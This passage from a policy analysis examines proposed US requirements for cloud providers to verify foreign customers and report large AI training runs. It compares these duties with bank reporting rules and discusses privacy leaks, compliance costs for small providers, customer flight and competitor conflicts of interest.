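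There would be far fewer training reports. If all the world's compute at the end of 2025 had gone into 90-day training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, there would have been about 1,750 runs a year. A small office could read that many reports, which nobody can do with 4.6 million. Checking every foreign customer's identity would be much closer in scale to what banks do.

| | American banks | American cloud providers |
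| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of companies | More than 4,000 | A few very large ones, with many smaller providers and resellers |
| What the company sees | The amount of each payment and who sends and receives it | The number of chips and hours, but not the code or its purpose |
| What it would report | Possible crimes, and cash transactions above $10,000 | Large training runs, which are usually legal |
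| Protection if a customer sues over a report | Yes, under a 1992 law | No general protection |
| International standards | More than 200 countries and territories have committed to them | None |

Interconnected, the source of the figure for banks, argues that the small number of important cloud companies is a strong reason for checks. It adds that the largest already serve banks and know how to meet strict audit requirements. The comparison with banks works well for verifying owners and keeping records. It also works for reports based on size, since rented chip-hours are as easy to count as dollars.

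The comparison with banking fails for reports of suspicious activity. A bank clerk who sees a string of cash deposits just under the $10,000 reporting threshold has some idea of what a crime looks like, but a cloud provider's employee who sees 20,000 chips in use has no comparable pattern to check for.

Heavy penalties can also encourage needless reports. Banks file when in doubt because missing a report can bring an enormous fine, while filing an unnecessary one costs very little. The 2024 proposal would have given cloud providers the same incentive, because its fines were large and its "could result" test was vague.

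### What a leak could reveal

The civil-liberties group CDT (2024) warned Commerce that the information collected under its proposal could become one of the "targets for malicious actors", and asked for changes to protect privacy. Providers never had to create these records, so none have leaked, but the danger is real. In 2023, hackers based in China broke into the email service of Microsoft, which would probably have had to file reports, and got into the account of Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, whose department would have received them.

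Commerce planned to ask how each foreign developer stored and protected its model weights, so the collected reports would have been a target for thieves, who could have used them to steal the weights. Commerce could reduce this risk by asking for less information, or by leaving the most sensitive answers with the developer and inspecting them there.

A dissident who rents a cheap American server to host a website may have more to fear from having their identity recorded than an AI company does. A compute threshold would exempt small customers like this, which is a strong argument for it over checks on every foreign account.

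### The burden on small providers

An official at a large US cloud company described collecting detailed customer information as laborious and costly, according to IBTimes UK's *US Wants Cloud Giants To Snitch On Foreign Clients*. Large companies, however, can best afford it. Commerce's estimates for the 2024 proposal work out at about $11,000 to $93,000 a year per firm. The higher figure would be negligible for Amazon but more than 9 per cent of revenue for a reseller with sales of $1 million.

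Banks show the same pattern. GAO looked at 11 banks and found that in 2018 complying with the main reporting law cost each of the three smallest about 2 per cent of its operating expenses, and each of the three largest less than 1 per cent. The sample is tiny, but the difference is what one would expect when much of the cost is fixed.

Interconnected predicted that duties on cloud companies would make the biggest ones bigger. The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, had something like this effect at first. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* that websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology vendors for EU visitors in the week after enforcement began. Websites tended to keep the largest vendors, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 per cent. Switching cloud providers is much harder than changing website vendors, so the effect might be slower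 or weaker in cloud computing.

Microsoft proposes that the largest providers share their checking tools with smaller ones, and says it is ready to. This would save small companies money but also make them depend on a competitor to meet a legal duty. A high reporting threshold would help them more, because a provider with 1,000 chips cannot host a frontier training run and would have nothing to report.

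### Whether foreign customers would leave

When Commerce published its proposal, Fortune (2024) reported that American cloud companies had worried that restrictions would put them at a disadvantage if allied countries adopted nothing similar. Lawfare predicted that allies would be concerned about privacy, their dependence on American technology firms and the reach of US law. The proposal never took effect, so nobody knows how many customers American providers would have lost.

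There is better evidence that foreign governments and companies want alternatives. A French politician compared the June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's models to a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, and Canadian prime minister Mark Carney called it a lesson in relying on too few providers, according to TNW (2026). A power to cut off compute would probably alarm them more than a requirement that customers identify themselves.

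American companies already sell products to customers who worry about control of their data. *Microsoft expands sovereign cloud offerings as data control concerns grow* (Singal, 2026) reports that Microsoft has expanded its "sovereign" cloud products, which give customers more control over encryption keys, operations and AI work, and can run in disconnected environments. A customer could therefore stay with Microsoft and still let it see much less. This is hard to reconcile with the white paper, because a provider cannot easily look for misuse on machines that are cut off from its network.

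So far, customers who want an alternative to the American cloud providers have generally not switched. Synergy Research Group reported in 2025 that European companies' share of their home cloud market had fallen from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent. Those figures predate the Anthropic episode, but the three largest American providers' share of worldwide cloud revenue had fallen only slightly by the third quarter of 2026.

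American checks would give large Chinese customers less reason to leave US providers than they would give a Danish or Brazilian start-up. The November 2026 rule already makes data centres abroad check the Chinese customers, while a local provider might ask the start-up for much less. Common international standards, which Microsoft and Egan and Heim both recommend, would reduce the start-up's incentive to leave, but such standards took decades to establish in banking.

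### Reporting on a competitor

Semafor described a problem with reporting duties in 2023. If a promising start-up rented compute from Microsoft's Azure to build a rival to ChatGPT, Microsoft would have to report the start-up to the authorities, even though Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT.

Microsoft might learn little from the report itself, since it would already have the start-up's bill. The extra questions are more worrying, because a provider that has to ask about training methods, planned dates and security weaknesses learns things that would be useful to a competitor. The Federal Trade Commission's staff and Anthropic have both raised similar concerns about cloud partnerships, but misuse of reports to the government is still a prediction, and those concerns are not evidence that it has happened.

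A provider could also be too lenient. One that partly owns a developer loses money when an investigation delays the developer's next model, so it has a reason to interpret doubtful cases in the developer's favor.

The risk of favouritism depends on how much choice the provider has about what to report. Reports based on suspicion leave far more to the provider's judgment than a threshold calculated from chips and hours, where an auditor can check the arithmetic. Voluntary reporting is the easiest of the new policies for a provider to use selectively, even though it looks like the mildest. A provider with permission but no duty to report could tell Commerce about a rival's odd-looking customer relationships and stay quiet about its partner's, without breaking any rule.
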